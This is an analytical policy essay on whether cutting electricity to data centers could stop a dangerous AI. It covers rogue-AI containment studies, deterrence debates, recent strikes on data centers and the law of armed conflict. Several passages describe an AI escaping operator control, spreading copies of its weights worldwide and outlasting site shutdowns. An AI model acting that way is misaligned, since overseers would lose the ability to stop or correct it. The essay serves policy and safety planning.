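If an AI system beyond its operators' control runs at only one site, a complete loss of power there stops it, at least until someone restarts it. If it also runs elsewhere, losing one site reduces its computing power. That might slow it down and give people time to find the other copies, but it would not remove the danger.

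### Options against an AI that has spread worldwide

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), RAND scientist Michael Vermeer examines the most extreme version of this problem, in which a rogue AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens catastrophic harm. He considers only measures that might work worldwide and that the United States could take alone and at short notice.

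Vermeer set aside cutting power to data centers as too local. He also briefly considered physical strikes on power and computing infrastructure, but excluded them because they would be hard to carry out on a global scale. His paper therefore assesses the options that would remain if local measures came too late, not how well a power cut would work at a single site.

| Option | Intended effect | Main reasons for doubt |
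|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions high above the Earth | An electromagnetic pulse damages the electronics and power grids that the AI needs | Buildings may shield the computers; worldwide coverage could take hundreds of explosions; other nuclear powers might retaliate |
| Shutting down the internet | The AI can no longer spread or coordinate its copies | The internet has many alternative routes and many operators outside the United States; existing copies would remain |
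| AI tools built to fight the rogue AI | The tools compete with it for computing power or delete it from machines | The tools are speculative; they might fail or escape human control themselves |

The only way to find out how much damage the pulse would do is to set one off. Vermeer roughly calculates that it would take about 150 explosions to expose a tenth of the Earth's land to a strong pulse. People also depend on electricity and communications, so the attack would make sense only if it harmed the AI more than it harmed people's ability to fight back. The same is true of any deliberate blackout of a large region.

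An internet shutdown would have a similar drawback. Even if it contained the AI, people would still have to remove the AI from the machines running it and organize that work without the internet.

Vermeer considers the AI tools more likely to work. One possible advantage is that governments could give these tools whole data centers to run on, while a rogue AI might have to take whatever computing power it could. A government that had already cut power to its data centers would lose this advantage.

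He does see a use for power cuts in smaller emergencies. He suggests that if officials know where the AI is running and do not need a worldwide effect, they might cut power to a group of data centers or a region instead of using a nuclear pulse. This is a weak endorsement, since almost any measure would do less harm than nuclear explosions, but it supports the view that cutting power is most useful while the problem is still local.

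Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools may offer no effective solution once an AI has spread worldwide. He recommends preventing such a crisis and planning with other countries so that many local and national responses can happen quickly if prevention fails. Lawful disconnection would suit such a plan, since each government could switch off sites on its own territory. Sabotaging another country's power supply would make the necessary cooperation harder.

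### Knowing who or what is responsible

In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, the response depended on who or what was behind the attack. RAND ran the scenario, called Robot Insurgency, four times starting in spring 2025, with 50 participants in total. About a third were current or former US government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

The scenario began with a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure, which had already killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Participants did not know who was responsible, and the responses they preferred for each suspect were incompatible:

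- If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to forestall further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan.
- If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it.
- If the culprit was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks and stop it from spreading.

The United States could hardly mobilize against China and cooperate closely with it in the same week, so participants asked for better ways to trace AI-enabled attacks quickly and to tell accidents from deliberate acts.

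They also looked for "no-regret" options, meaning measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. One was to isolate data centers that the attacker might have compromised. Officials could do this by cutting a site's power or just its network connections. Either way, they would be acting within their own country, so a wrong guess about the attacker would not lead them to attack another state.

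Participants doubted that the government could shut down selected systems at short notice. They wanted to know which vulnerable infrastructure to disconnect first and expected to need help from the companies that owned or built the systems. Some also wanted to capture and study versions of the AI. An orderly shutdown would make that easier than a sudden power failure.

One week later in the game, participants learned that AI agents had caused the attack and were spreading through computer systems worldwide. Many thought current capabilities were inadequate and that an effective response might be nearly impossible by then. They discussed measures as mild as isolating one infected data center and as extreme as an electromagnetic pulse.

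The exercise is good evidence that attribution would divide officials over how to respond, but much weaker evidence about how quickly a real AI would spread, because the scenario's designers set that speed in advance. Vermeer is one of the report's four authors, so the exercise and his paper are not independent support for his pessimism about a late response.

### When cutting one site's power would matter

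Cutting the power to one site could stop a dangerous AI system only if several conditions held together:

- The system runs at that site alone, or at very few sites that officials can shut down together.
- Someone detects the danger early, before the system is running anywhere else.
- No copy of the weights exists elsewhere in the hands of anyone who might run it.
- The power cut covers the batteries, the generators and any power plant on the site, and it lasts until people have decided what to do with the system.

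These conditions are most likely to hold while a developer is training a new model or testing it internally. Few sites have enough processors to train the most advanced models, and the developer has not yet distributed the new model. Early detection is still difficult, because testers have to recognize the danger and tell someone able and willing to order a shutdown.

The third condition becomes much harder to meet after release. Running a finished model takes far fewer processors than training it, so a copy of the weights could run at a much smaller site. Tighter security for model weights, which Somani and colleagues recommend, may therefore do more to keep an emergency manageable than any plan for the power supply.

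Good protection against outages makes it harder to stop an AI system by cutting its power, because it relies on checkpoints stored elsewhere. A stored copy does nothing until someone runs it, so a power cut can still stop the system if the developer controls every copy and agrees not to run any of them.

The developer's staff are best placed to know whether all this is true, and their own government can require them to disclose what they know and to shut the site down, including its backup supply.

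A foreign government would have to guess how many copies of the AI system existed and how many sites ran them. If it attacked the power supply, it would also depend on the developer to leave the system off afterwards. A developer that had recognized the danger would probably have shut the system down already, while one that denied the danger could restart it elsewhere.

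## Whether the threat would deter a rival or start a war

A government that cut the power to a rival's data center would be guessing what ran inside. Its threat can deter the rival only if the rival expects it to act on such guesses and accept the consequences. Critics of MAIM doubt that a government would do so. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND went further in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), a reply to *Superintelligence Strategy*, and warned that MAIM could itself lead to war. Most of the dispute concerns attacks on AI projects in general, but an attack on the power supply raises further difficulties.

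### Seeing a rival cross a red line

Wildeford and Delaney argue that AI development has no event as hard to miss as a nuclear launch, because a project grows in small steps and no single step obviously calls for a response. Even if the developer worked in the open, a rival could misjudge how dangerous the model was.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, finds it hard to imagine that intelligence on a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war. He quotes the earlier RAND commentary's warning of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side would watch the other so suspiciously that mistakes became likely. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also warns that reliable observation is harder than the MAIM proposal acknowledges.

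Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does have a red line, which is fully autonomous AI research (the "intelligence recursion"). David Abecassis of MIRI had objected that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time at months to years.

They also argue that deterrence does not need an exact line. Courts enforce laws that require "reasonable" conduct without precisely defining it, and governments can use continuing talks to explain how they would respond to particular developments. They concede that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would not work. Delaney draws a parallel with Russia, which does not know exactly which jet or drone incursion would make a NATO country shoot but is probably more careful than it would be if NATO countries never shot.

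These examples show that a threat can work without a precise limit, but in each case others can detect the act. NATO's radar picks up the aircraft, and a court hears evidence about the conduct. A recursion happens inside a data center and may look much like ordinary work from outside. Electricity use shows roughly how much computing a site is doing, but not whether the servers are designing the next model or answering customers. Delaney adds that a recursion is also a matter of degree, since AI systems can take over research gradually.

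Hendrycks and Khoja therefore explain more convincingly how a state could communicate a red line than how it could tell whether another state had crossed it. Lax security at AI companies makes this easier to detect for now. If security improves, rivals would depend on inspections, which the suspected state would have to agree to.

### Whether a state would risk retaliation

Wildeford and Delaney consider the danger of retaliation the biggest problem for the threat's credibility. They cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, under which the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

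Hendrycks and Khoja use the same kind of threat as an example of successful deterrence, which weakens the case for attacking the grid. If a vague nuclear threat has kept rivals from attacking the American power grid, it should also discourage them from attacking the part that feeds a data center. A plant that serves only one AI site might fall outside the threat, but an attacker could not be sure of that.

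A rough calculation shows what a government would have to believe before it attacked. An attack makes sense only if

p × s × L > r × W

Here p is the chance that the rival's project would lead to domination if left alone, and s is the chance that the attack would prevent it. L is the loss from being dominated, r is the increase in the chance of war due to the attack, and W is the loss from that war.

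As an invented example, suppose a government considers domination and war equally bad and puts p at 30%. If the attack has a 20% chance of preventing domination, the government should accept an added risk of war of up to 6%. If the attack has an 80% chance, the limit rises to 24%. A power outage that only delays the project has a low s, so the government should risk little chance of war to cause one. The rival can make the same estimate and will discount a threat that seems too risky to carry out.

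Mazarr doubts that an attack could achieve enough. He says that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Interrupting one project might require hitting far fewer targets, but that would leave the developer more places to move its work.

Mazarr's objection about timing is harder to answer. A state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could use it to prevent the attack. Its rival would therefore have to act early, when the evidence was weakest, or risk waiting until the threat no longer worked.

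A government also cannot count on a cyberattack, the mildest form of attack, to succeed. *Against racing to AGI* points out that even in wars between states with strong cyber forces, few cyberattacks have had very large effects. This is a problem for Hendrycks, who prefers cyberattacks to missile strikes. If a cyberattack failed, the government would have to back down or do something more dangerous.

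Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to prepare for such attacks anyway, because intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it as part of their job. Wildeford and Delaney object that people now see training an AI model as normal business and a missile strike on a data center as unthinkable. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms follow strategic realities, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

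Norms may change, but preparing an attack is a much smaller step than launching one. Norms would also have to change in the country under threat. If its leaders still regarded the data center as an ordinary business, they would see the attacker as the aggressor.

The threatened state can also make its own threats. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which the United States could promise massive retaliation, harden its AI projects and make its progress difficult to judge. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without close coordination on red lines. Such a policy would raise r and lower s, and the United States could adopt it without China's consent.

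Either side could be bluffing. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing, so American leaders might dismiss a real one. China could show that it was serious by moving gradually up the escalation ladder that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, but each step would give the United States a reason to retaliate.

### Whether the target would see the attack as limited

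Delaney warns that an attack on AI infrastructure may look more hostile than the attacker intended, because that infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) does not settle how escalatory such an attack would be, but suggests that this depends heavily on how much the rival's armed forces rely on AI.

Attacking the grid makes the attacker's purpose harder to judge. In the first hours, officials would see a blackout and might not know whether the attacker wanted to stop one data center or was preparing for a wider war. The attacker could privately assure them that it only wanted to stop the data center, but a state planning a larger attack would have good reason to say the same.

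*Against racing to AGI* describes how deterrence could become more dangerous over time. As AI projects improve their security, cyberattacks and covert sabotage may stop working, which would leave missile strikes as the only credible threat. A government might then wrongly conclude that a rival was training its most advanced system in a particular data center, fire on the site and risk nuclear war. Deterrence also depends on every important decision-maker understanding how it works. A government that does not realize its project looks like a bid for dominance may see an attack as unprovoked.

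Hendrycks and Khoja do not respond to that paper by name, but their reply to other critics addresses many of the same points. They recommend agreeing on an escalation ladder, talking regularly about red lines, and avoiding forms of hardening that rivals could see as a drastic escalation.

The idea that an early, limited attack can reveal a red line works poorly for attacks on the power supply. Causing a brief power failure is the least provocative attack of this kind, but the rival could easily mistake it for an accident like the 2024 line fault in Virginia. To make its message clear, the attacking state would have to claim the attack or cause damage that was obviously deliberate, and either would put more pressure on the rival to respond.

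### Whether a race without deterrence would be safer

Hendrycks and Khoja's broadest reply is that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race to superintelligence. Poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs could provoke an attack even if nobody had adopted MAIM. A country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also predicts that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

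This is a fair point about how to count the risk. In the calculation above, r is only the war risk that an attack adds to the existing risk. *Against racing to AGI* accepts that a race would increase the danger of nuclear escalation too, and leaves open whether deterrence or a race is worse.

Mazarr rejects the choice between them. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so that no single moment gives one country complete dominance. To him, neither American nor Chinese leaders currently seem to expect such a moment. He proposes that both governments formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States make its own AI infrastructure harder to disable by dispersing it and adding redundancy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller,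 2026) also proposes deterring conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient.

Mazarr would therefore expect a well-protected power supply to make peace more stable, because an attacker would gain less from striking it. But a supporter of MAIM would argue that heavy protection can signal a bid for dominance and may push a frightened rival toward using missiles.

If an attack on the power supply is unlikely to work, a moderately worried government will probably give up on it, but one that expects to lose its independence within months may turn to something worse. Developers also buy backup power to keep paying customers online, so a rival that treated every generator as preparation for a race would often be mistaken.

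### Iran's strikes on Amazon data centers

This debate had no case of a state attacking a large commercial cloud company's data centers until March 1, 2026, when Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services sites in the United Arab Emirates during Iran's war with the United States and Israel. Debris from a nearby strike damaged a third site, in Bahrain, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defense research institute RUSI. The commentary calls the attacks the first use of physical force against public cloud infrastructure.

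The strikes disrupted payments, banking and other services for businesses and consumers in the Emirates and nearby countries. Amazon advised customers to move their work to data centers outside the conflict area. RUSI does not report how long the damaged sites took to recover. For customers who could move, how long the move took mattered more than the repairs.

Iran's Revolutionary Guard told state media that it wanted to identify the sites' role in supporting enemy military and intelligence operations. After the attacks, the Iranian news agency Tasnim published a list of "legitimate targets" that included other American technology companies. RUSI considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the United States or Israel used these particular sites for military work. It suggests that Iran also wanted to hurt the Gulf states' reputation as safe places to invest and to make ordinary people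 feel the effects of the war.

If Iran hoped to scare off investors, it had little visible success in the first months of the war. *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026) reports that the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar were still planning 8 to 10 GW of AI computing capacity. The Emirati ambassador in Washington said his country was "doubling down" on American technology. Brookfield, a large investment company, confirmed that its $20 billion data center partnership with Qatar's sovereign wealth fund would go ahead.

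Soliman concludes that the strikes failed, but he was writing less than three months after them and relied partly on conversations with Gulf officials, who have reason to sound confident. He also reports that the large American cloud companies had said little about their plans and that some were waiting. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that the attacks did not quickly change the policy of governments that see AI as central to their economic future. Those governments are a better guide than private investors to how a state would react to MAIM.

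The threat may lead to better defenses. Soliman recommends spreading sites out, giving them redundant power and cooling, and protecting them with air defenses. By his figures, Gulf defenses had kept about 95% of Iran's missiles and drones from hitting anything by early May, but 403 had still hit something. Defenses like these would make an attack on a particular site unreliable, but a government still could not promise a developer complete safety.

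### The strikes on Yandex data centers

Over four days in October 2026, drones damaged three data centers belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest technology company. Yandex runs the country's leading search engine and a cloud service, and develops AI models.

| Date | Site | Effect | Evidence on who did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 8 | Sasovo, Ryazan region | A fire stopped all operations | President Volodymyr Zelensky said Ukraine was "responding" to attacks on its own data centers |
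| October 9 | Kaluga region | Several modules stopped working completely | A Ukrainian arms maker said Ukraine had used its drones |
| October 11 | Vladimir region | All operations stopped | News reports attribute it to Ukraine's drone campaign |

Ukraine was very likely responsible, although its government did not claim each strike. Zelensky said Ukraine responds "in mirror-like fashion" but that he could not share all the details, according to The Free Press Journal's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days*. The arms maker's statement about Kaluga comes from IBC World News' *Ukraine Strikes Yandex Data Centre in Russia*.

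The intended targets were less certain at first. The Sasovo data center stands on the grounds of a machine-tool plant that supplies the Russian defense industry, and The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack* left open whether the drones were aimed at the data center or the plant. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* was similarly cautious about Kaluga. But one company's data centers were hit three times in four days, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

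The Sasovo strike put one zone of Yandex's cloud completely out of service, according to The Insider's *Drones attack two Yandex data centers in two days*. Users had trouble with the websites of Russian Railways, news outlets and a large property platform, and a state bus company near Moscow could not sell tickets online. Yandex said its main consumer services kept working, but users reported problems with its email, file storage and payments. Yandex's shares fell by about 3%.

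Nobody was hurt at the Kaluga site, but Fakti.bg's *Yandex data center in Kaluga hit by drone strike* reports that nine people were injured across the region that night, when Russian air defenses shot down 26 drones.

Yandex's redundancy helped less with each strike. After the strike on Sasovo, Yandex advised customers to move to its other cloud zones. After the strike on Vladimir, it said its remaining capacity was unstable and told customers to use any other recovery plan they had, Cybernews' *Drone attack takes another Yandex data center offline* (2026) reports. It also arranged for competing cloud companies to take in customers' data and services. On October 11 its cloud still had limited functionality, and the company had not said when the damaged sites would return.

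The effect on AI development is unknown. Sasovo houses two of the three supercomputers that Yandex uses to develop its AI models, but the company could not say whether the damaged equipment there was recoverable. If both machines are out of use for long, Yandex's next models could show how much a developer loses when most of its training hardware stops at the same time.

Russian and Ukrainian attacks on each other's data centers have so far led to retaliation and more protection. Russia had been striking Ukrainian data centers and telecommunications for about a month before Sasovo, and one attack briefly cut off the internet for 100,000 households. Ukraine responded in kind and is moving digital infrastructure underground.

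Russia was already preparing for such attacks. According to The Record's *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats*, President Vladimir Putin signed a decree in late August that lets the government temporarily take over critical infrastructure whose operators fail to protect it, and data center operators planned to spend more on physical defenses. Businesses were also discussing data centers in countries friendly to Moscow. This resembles the hardening that *Against racing to AGI* warns of, though war gives both Russia and Ukraine reasons to protect almost everything.

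### From open war to peacetime

These strikes are weak evidence of whether an attack would start a war, because Iran, Ukraine and their enemies were already fighting. An attacker in peacetime has to consider whether sabotage could start one. Ukraine struck data centers in Russia, a nuclear-armed country, but the two had been at war for more than four years, so hitting a new type of target was a much smaller escalation than the same strike would be between two states at peace.

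The attackers also had different aims than a state carrying out a MAIM attack would. Zelensky presented Ukraine's actions as retaliation, while Iran spoke of military support. Neither demanded that a developer stop a dangerous project, so these attacks don't show whether threatening a strike to make that demand would have worked. Yandex is also not at the frontier. Its competitor Sberbank estimates that Russian developers are six to nine months behind American and Chinese ones. The Kaluga site was designed for 63 MW, about a sixteenth of a gigawatt.

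Finally, the drones hit the data centers themselves. Yandex mentioned electricity problems at Sasovo, but there was also a fire on the site, so the case does not show what would happen if an attacker damaged only the outside power supply.

The two wars cast doubt on Hendrycks's assumption that a power plant is a milder target than a data center. In the Gulf, Iran struck data centers in March. In late May, Soliman still described American strikes on Iranian power plants, followed by Iranian strikes on Gulf energy sites, as a possibility that would bring "a different order of risk". In the war between Russia and Ukraine, attacks began with energy facilities and later spread to data centers. Governments apparently have no fixed ranking of these targets. Neither war tests the cyberattack on a plant that Hendrycks had in mind, but an attacker could not assume that its rival would share his ranking.

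Better evidence could come from cyberattacks or sabotage against AI data centers or their power supply by a state not at war with the victim. It would help most to know whether the victim identified the attacker, whether it believed the attack was limited, and how it responded, but much of this might stay secret for years. Public statements of doctrine would provide evidence sooner. If the United States or China declared that it would treat an attack on a data center's power as an attack on its critical infrastructure, the threat would become much less credible. A formal promise to tolerate limited interference would make it more credible, but no government is likely to make one.

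Exercises could test how officials interpret an attack by giving groups of experienced American and Chinese officials the same crisis and changing one detail at a time, such as whether the attacker hit a data center or a substation, broke equipment or only switched it off, and admitted responsibility or stayed silent. If groups facing a damaged substation chose much harsher responses than those facing a damaged data center, that would be evidence that attacking the grid is not the gentler option. Participants know that nobody will die, so the differences between groups would be more informative than how often any group chose war.

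Intelligence analysts could also test whether they can tell when a red line has been crossed. A cooperating company could tell the organizers how much of its research was done by AI, while analysts tried to estimate this from electricity use, hiring and other outside signs. If the analysts often mistook a busy commercial service for an intelligence recursion, a government would have little basis for attacking on such evidence. Success would be less conclusive, because a rival trying to hide its work would be harder to assess than a volunteer.

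## Harm to civilians and the law

Two separate bodies of law would apply to an attack on a rival's power supply. The UN Charter governs whether a state may use force. The law of armed conflict governs what it may attack and how, and binds aggressors and defenders equally. A state with a good reason to fight can therefore still commit a war crime by blacking out a town, and a strike can be illegal aggression even if it harms no civilians.

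### The ban on force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from using or threatening force against each other. According to a committee at the ICTY, the UN tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia, states may use force in self-defense and "for very few other purposes". Besides self-defense, the main exception is a mandate from the Security Council, where the United States, China and Russia each have a veto.

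A missile strike on a power plant is plainly a use of force. A cyberattack that wrecks equipment probably is too, because governments that have published a view mostly judge cyber operations by their effects. A temporary disruption that breaks nothing is a less clear case. Many lawyers would call it illegal interference in another state's affairs but not a use of force, which is one more reason to prefer temporary disruption to physical disabling.

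The ban on threats of force is awkward for MAIM, which relies on threats. In a 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said that declaring a readiness to use force is an illegal threat if using that force would be illegal. Under this rule, a state may promise to fight back when attacked, but it may threaten to sabotage an AI project only if the sabotage itself would be lawful. Governments often make illegal threats and rarely face consequences, but one that published such a threat as official doctrine would find it harder to win allies' support.

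### Acting before an attack

Article 51 preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers take these words literally and think a state must wait for the attack to begin. Others accept force against an imminent attack. Their traditional standard comes from a dispute that began in 1837, when British forces crossed into the United States and burned the *Caroline*, a steamer that was supplying Canadian rebels. Daniel Webster, who later took up the case as American secretary of state, wrote that the need for self-defense had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

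The United States and Britain now interpret imminence more flexibly, also considering how severe and how likely the attack is and whether the defender would get another chance to stop it. Most governments still reject preventive force against a danger that might develop later. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* describes the preventive doctrines that followed the September 11 attacks as "legally contested".

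Hendrycks and Khoja call MAIM preemption, but lawyers would classify most of it as prevention, because the state would act before its rival had a finished weapon or a plan to use it. The closest precedent is Israel's 1981 destruction of an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which Israel said Iraq would use to make bombs. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the strike as a clear violation of the Charter. Far fewer governments protested when Israel destroyed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007. This suggests that the political consequences of preventive force vary a great deal, though the weaker reaction did not make the strike lawful.

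An AI project would rarely meet even the flexible standard. Training a model is not an armed attack, and neither is gaining an economic or scientific lead, however large. The worried government would need evidence that its rival intended to use the system for violence soon, and that cutting the power could prevent this when milder measures could not.

Cutting power to a site might be lawful self-defense if intelligence showed that a rival's armed forces were about to use a system there to disable another country's nuclear forces. But Mazarr's objection about timing applies here too, because a government that acts while sabotage is still easy will usually have acted too early for the act to be lawful.

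The legal argument is different if an AI system has escaped its operators' control and is already killing people from a site abroad. An attack is then under way, but perhaps no state ordered it. Some governments claim a right to use force in a country that is "unwilling or unable" to stop armed groups on its territory, and they might extend that claim to a runaway AI system. Other governments dispute the claim even for armed groups. Force would also be unnecessary if the host country were willing to switch the site off.

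Political caution may restrain even governments that find a legal argument for an attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that states have fought preventive wars when they feared a rival's growing power, but says it is hard to imagine one over a nuclear-armed rival's "ostensibly harmless activity".

### When electricity supply is a lawful target

A single attack can trigger the law of armed conflict. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* concludes that Iran's bombardment of the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain started an armed conflict with both countries. A state that started a confrontation over AI by bombing a substation would likewise have to follow the targeting rules from the first strike.

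Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets out these rules in the most detail. China, Russia and Ukraine are parties to it, but the United States, Israel and Iran are not. The core rules also exist as customary law, which comes from the general practice of states and binds all states.

| Rule | What it requires | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Military objective | The target must contribute effectively to military action, and damaging it must offer a definite military advantage at the time | All states |
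| Proportionality | Expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage | All states |
| Precautions | The attacker must check the target, take feasible steps to reduce civilian harm, and give a warning if circumstances permit | All states |
| Constant care | The attacker must try to spare civilians even from hardship that the proportionality rule ignores | Parties to the Protocol; lawyers disagree about the rest |
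| No reprisals against civilian objects | A state may not answer violations by attacking civilian objects | Parties to the Protocol; the United States denies that the rule is customary |

According to Newsday, the Red Cross considers energy systems that provide essential services to civilians to be "in principle civilian objects". They can lose that status through military use. Michael Schmitt, an American professor of international law, explains in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Power Infrastructure under International Humanitarian Law* (2022) that equipment supplying power to an army can be a military objective even if civilians use far more of that power. Parts of the grid that the army does not rely on remain civilian if an attacker can strike the rest separately. Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, also warns against treating a whole network as one target just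 because its parts are connected.

Expected future military use can be enough to make a facility a lawful target. In 2005 the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission decided, by majority, that Ethiopia had lawfully bombed Eritrea's Hirgigo power station in 2000. The plant was still under construction, but the area it would supply included a naval facility. Andemariam, Tesfalidet and Affa (2025) dispute the decision in *Critiquing the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission’s Interpretation of the Rules*. Schmitt accepts the principle but requires evidence that future military use is highly likely. A looser test would make almost every large data center a target, because nearly any advanced model might someday have a military use.

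An attacker who doubts whether a data center is a military target must treat it as civilian. This is a serious obstacle for MAIM, since the attacker would be guessing what runs inside. Just Security adds that a state may not attack a data center to find out what it does, which Iranian media suggested Iran had done. A data center that trained a military model in the past is not a lawful target for that reason if it now does only civilian work.

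The United States applies a wider definition of a military objective than most countries. It includes objects that sustain an enemy's war effort economically, such as industries that earn export revenue. A group of experts that included Schmitt found no basis for this in existing law. Rachel VanLandingham, a former legal adviser at US Central Command, calls the United States' interpretation of its obligations "pretty stretched" in Axios' *Trump's Iran threats raise moral stakes for military members* (2026). Under the American definition, a profitable commercial AI company could become a target. Because the United States leads in AI hardware, it would have the most to lose if its rivals adopted the same definition.

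This disagreement became practical in spring 2026, when President Trump threatened to destroy all of Iran's power plants. In Lawfire's *Two distinct reasons striking Iran’s power plants is lawful* (2026), Charles Dunlap, a retired American military lawyer, argued that Iran's armed forces depended on the same grid as civilians. His later essay, Lawfire's *There may be legal basis for striking parts of Iran’s electrical grid* (2026), defended strikes on parts of the grid. Schmitt called Trump's words "clearly a threat of unlawful action", according to Oneindia's *Trump's Threatened Destruction of Iran's Power Plants Could Be Considered War Crime*. He agreed that a plant supplying a military base could be a target under certain conditions. Both lawyers would therefore want to know what each plant supplied, which a threat against every plant does not take into account.

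The law also limits which benefits an attacker may count as military advantages. Schmitt's expert group excluded advantages that are only political, psychological or economic. This rules out much of what a state would hope to gain from MAIM, such as frightening investors, slowing a rival's economy and pushing its leaders toward negotiations.

### What power loss does to civilians

Water supplies can fail soon after electricity does because most systems need pumps. Human Rights Watch (2022) reported that Russian strikes on November 23, 2022, left all of Kyiv, about three million people, without water for the day. According to an opinion article in The Salt Lake Tribune (2024), when Baghdad lost electricity in 1991, the outage disrupted water and sewage treatment and caused typhoid and cholera epidemics. Sanctions and other war damage also harmed public health in Iraq, so it is hard to say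 how many of those illnesses the power loss caused.

In cold weather, a long power outage endangers people in their homes. RFE/RL's *Ukraine's Long, Cold Wait For Justice As Russia Strikes Energy Targets* reports that attacks on energy targets left up to a million people in subzero temperatures in January 2026. That month, the former head of Ukraine's grid company died of an electric shock while repairing a damaged substation. According to IWPR, a war reporting organization, the entire water system froze in one Kyiv apartment building, and a family that moved in with relatives lost heating there too after another strike.

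Hospitals usually have generators, but people who rely on medical equipment at home may not, as the death in Moore County showed. Schmitt notes that Russia's strikes also disrupted medical care and emergency response. ICRC (2023) warns that many cities depend on a few sources of energy, and that aid organizations cannot make up for the collapse of a whole system.

These are mostly effects of repeated strikes on a national grid, which continued into a fifth winter. *The War on the Grid* (Global Rift, 2026) reports that one night of attacks in October 2026 left at least 600,000 Ukrainians without power, by President Zelensky's count. A single outage near one data center would affect far fewer people, but water pumps, heating and medical equipment would stop for the same reasons.

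Shutting down a data center can itself harm civilians. A 2021 fire at a French data center took more than 3.6 million web pages offline, according to Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026).

The proportionality test covers deaths, injuries, illness and physical damage, but not inconvenience or financial loss, even when severe. The US military's legal manual includes deaths that occur "very soon after the attack" because a connected hospital lost power, but it excludes remote harms as too hard to predict. Schmitt and most other experts ask whether the attacker could have foreseen the harm. After the attacks on power systems in Iraq and Ukraine, it would be hard for a government to claim that it had not foreseen failing water supplies or freezing homes.

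### Two invented cases

Suppose two states are at war, and one power line supplies only a military site where AI systems analyze intelligence for current operations. The line is a military objective. The attacker must still confirm that nobody else depends on it and consider the risk to anyone who lives or works nearby. Civilian harm should be small, however, and the attack would probably be lawful. If the site had backup power and its work could move elsewhere, cutting the line would bring less military advantage, but still some.

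The answer changes if the site is only training a model that might help the army in three years, because the military advantage of attacking it is speculative. If the two states are at peace, the attack is illegal without a valid claim of self-defense, however few civilians it harms.

Suppose a substation supplies the intelligence site together with a town of 30,000 people and its hospital. The substation can be a military objective because the site uses it. If the attacker could gain a similar advantage by cutting power only to the site, it would have to do that instead. Otherwise, it would have to weigh the harm to the town.

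Suppose the site has backup power for two days, the hospital has it for three, and most homes have none. If repairs take four days, as they did in Moore County, most homes lose power for four days and the hospital for one, while the site loses two days of computing. During the first two days, the attack hurts only civilians. If crews restored power within that time, the attacker would have harmed the town without any military gain.

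Shutting down a site for two days is a small military advantage when its work can move elsewhere, and a midwinter blackout for 30,000 people would very likely be excessive in comparison. The case would be closer if the site were guiding missile strikes that week and had no substitute. American lawyers might also argue that deaths at the hospital on the fourth day did not come "very soon" after the attack, although the attacker could certainly have foreseen them. The ICTY committee would leave such judgments to a "reasonable military commander", but it accepts that a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander would probably weigh the advantage and the harm differently.

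If the site belongs to an AI company with no military work, the substation is a civilian object and the attacker may not legally strike it. Many of the projects that worry supporters of MAIM are commercial, so this may be the most common case. A government could argue that its rival would immediately turn a commercial superintelligence into a weapon, but it would need evidence that military use was highly likely.

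The state that hosts a data center must also take feasible steps to separate military computing from civilian services. Just Security gives the example of South Korea, which built a dedicated data center for defense. For electricity, this would mean a supply that no town shares, as the proposals for remote siting require. Even if the state ignores this duty, an attacker must still consider harm to the townspeople.

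### How lawyers judged Iraq and Serbia

In 1991 the American-led coalition attacked Iraq's electricity supply to weaken the country's air defenses and weapons programs. The US Department of Defense said the attacks could be effective only if they disrupted almost the entire grid, and it justified the harm to civilians by the grid's military use. Human Rights Watch questioned whether that harm was excessive and whether the coalition, which controlled the skies, could have chosen other targets. No international court ruled on the dispute. In the 2003 invasion, American and allied forces did not attack Iraq's power plants and chose weapons designed to limit physical damage.

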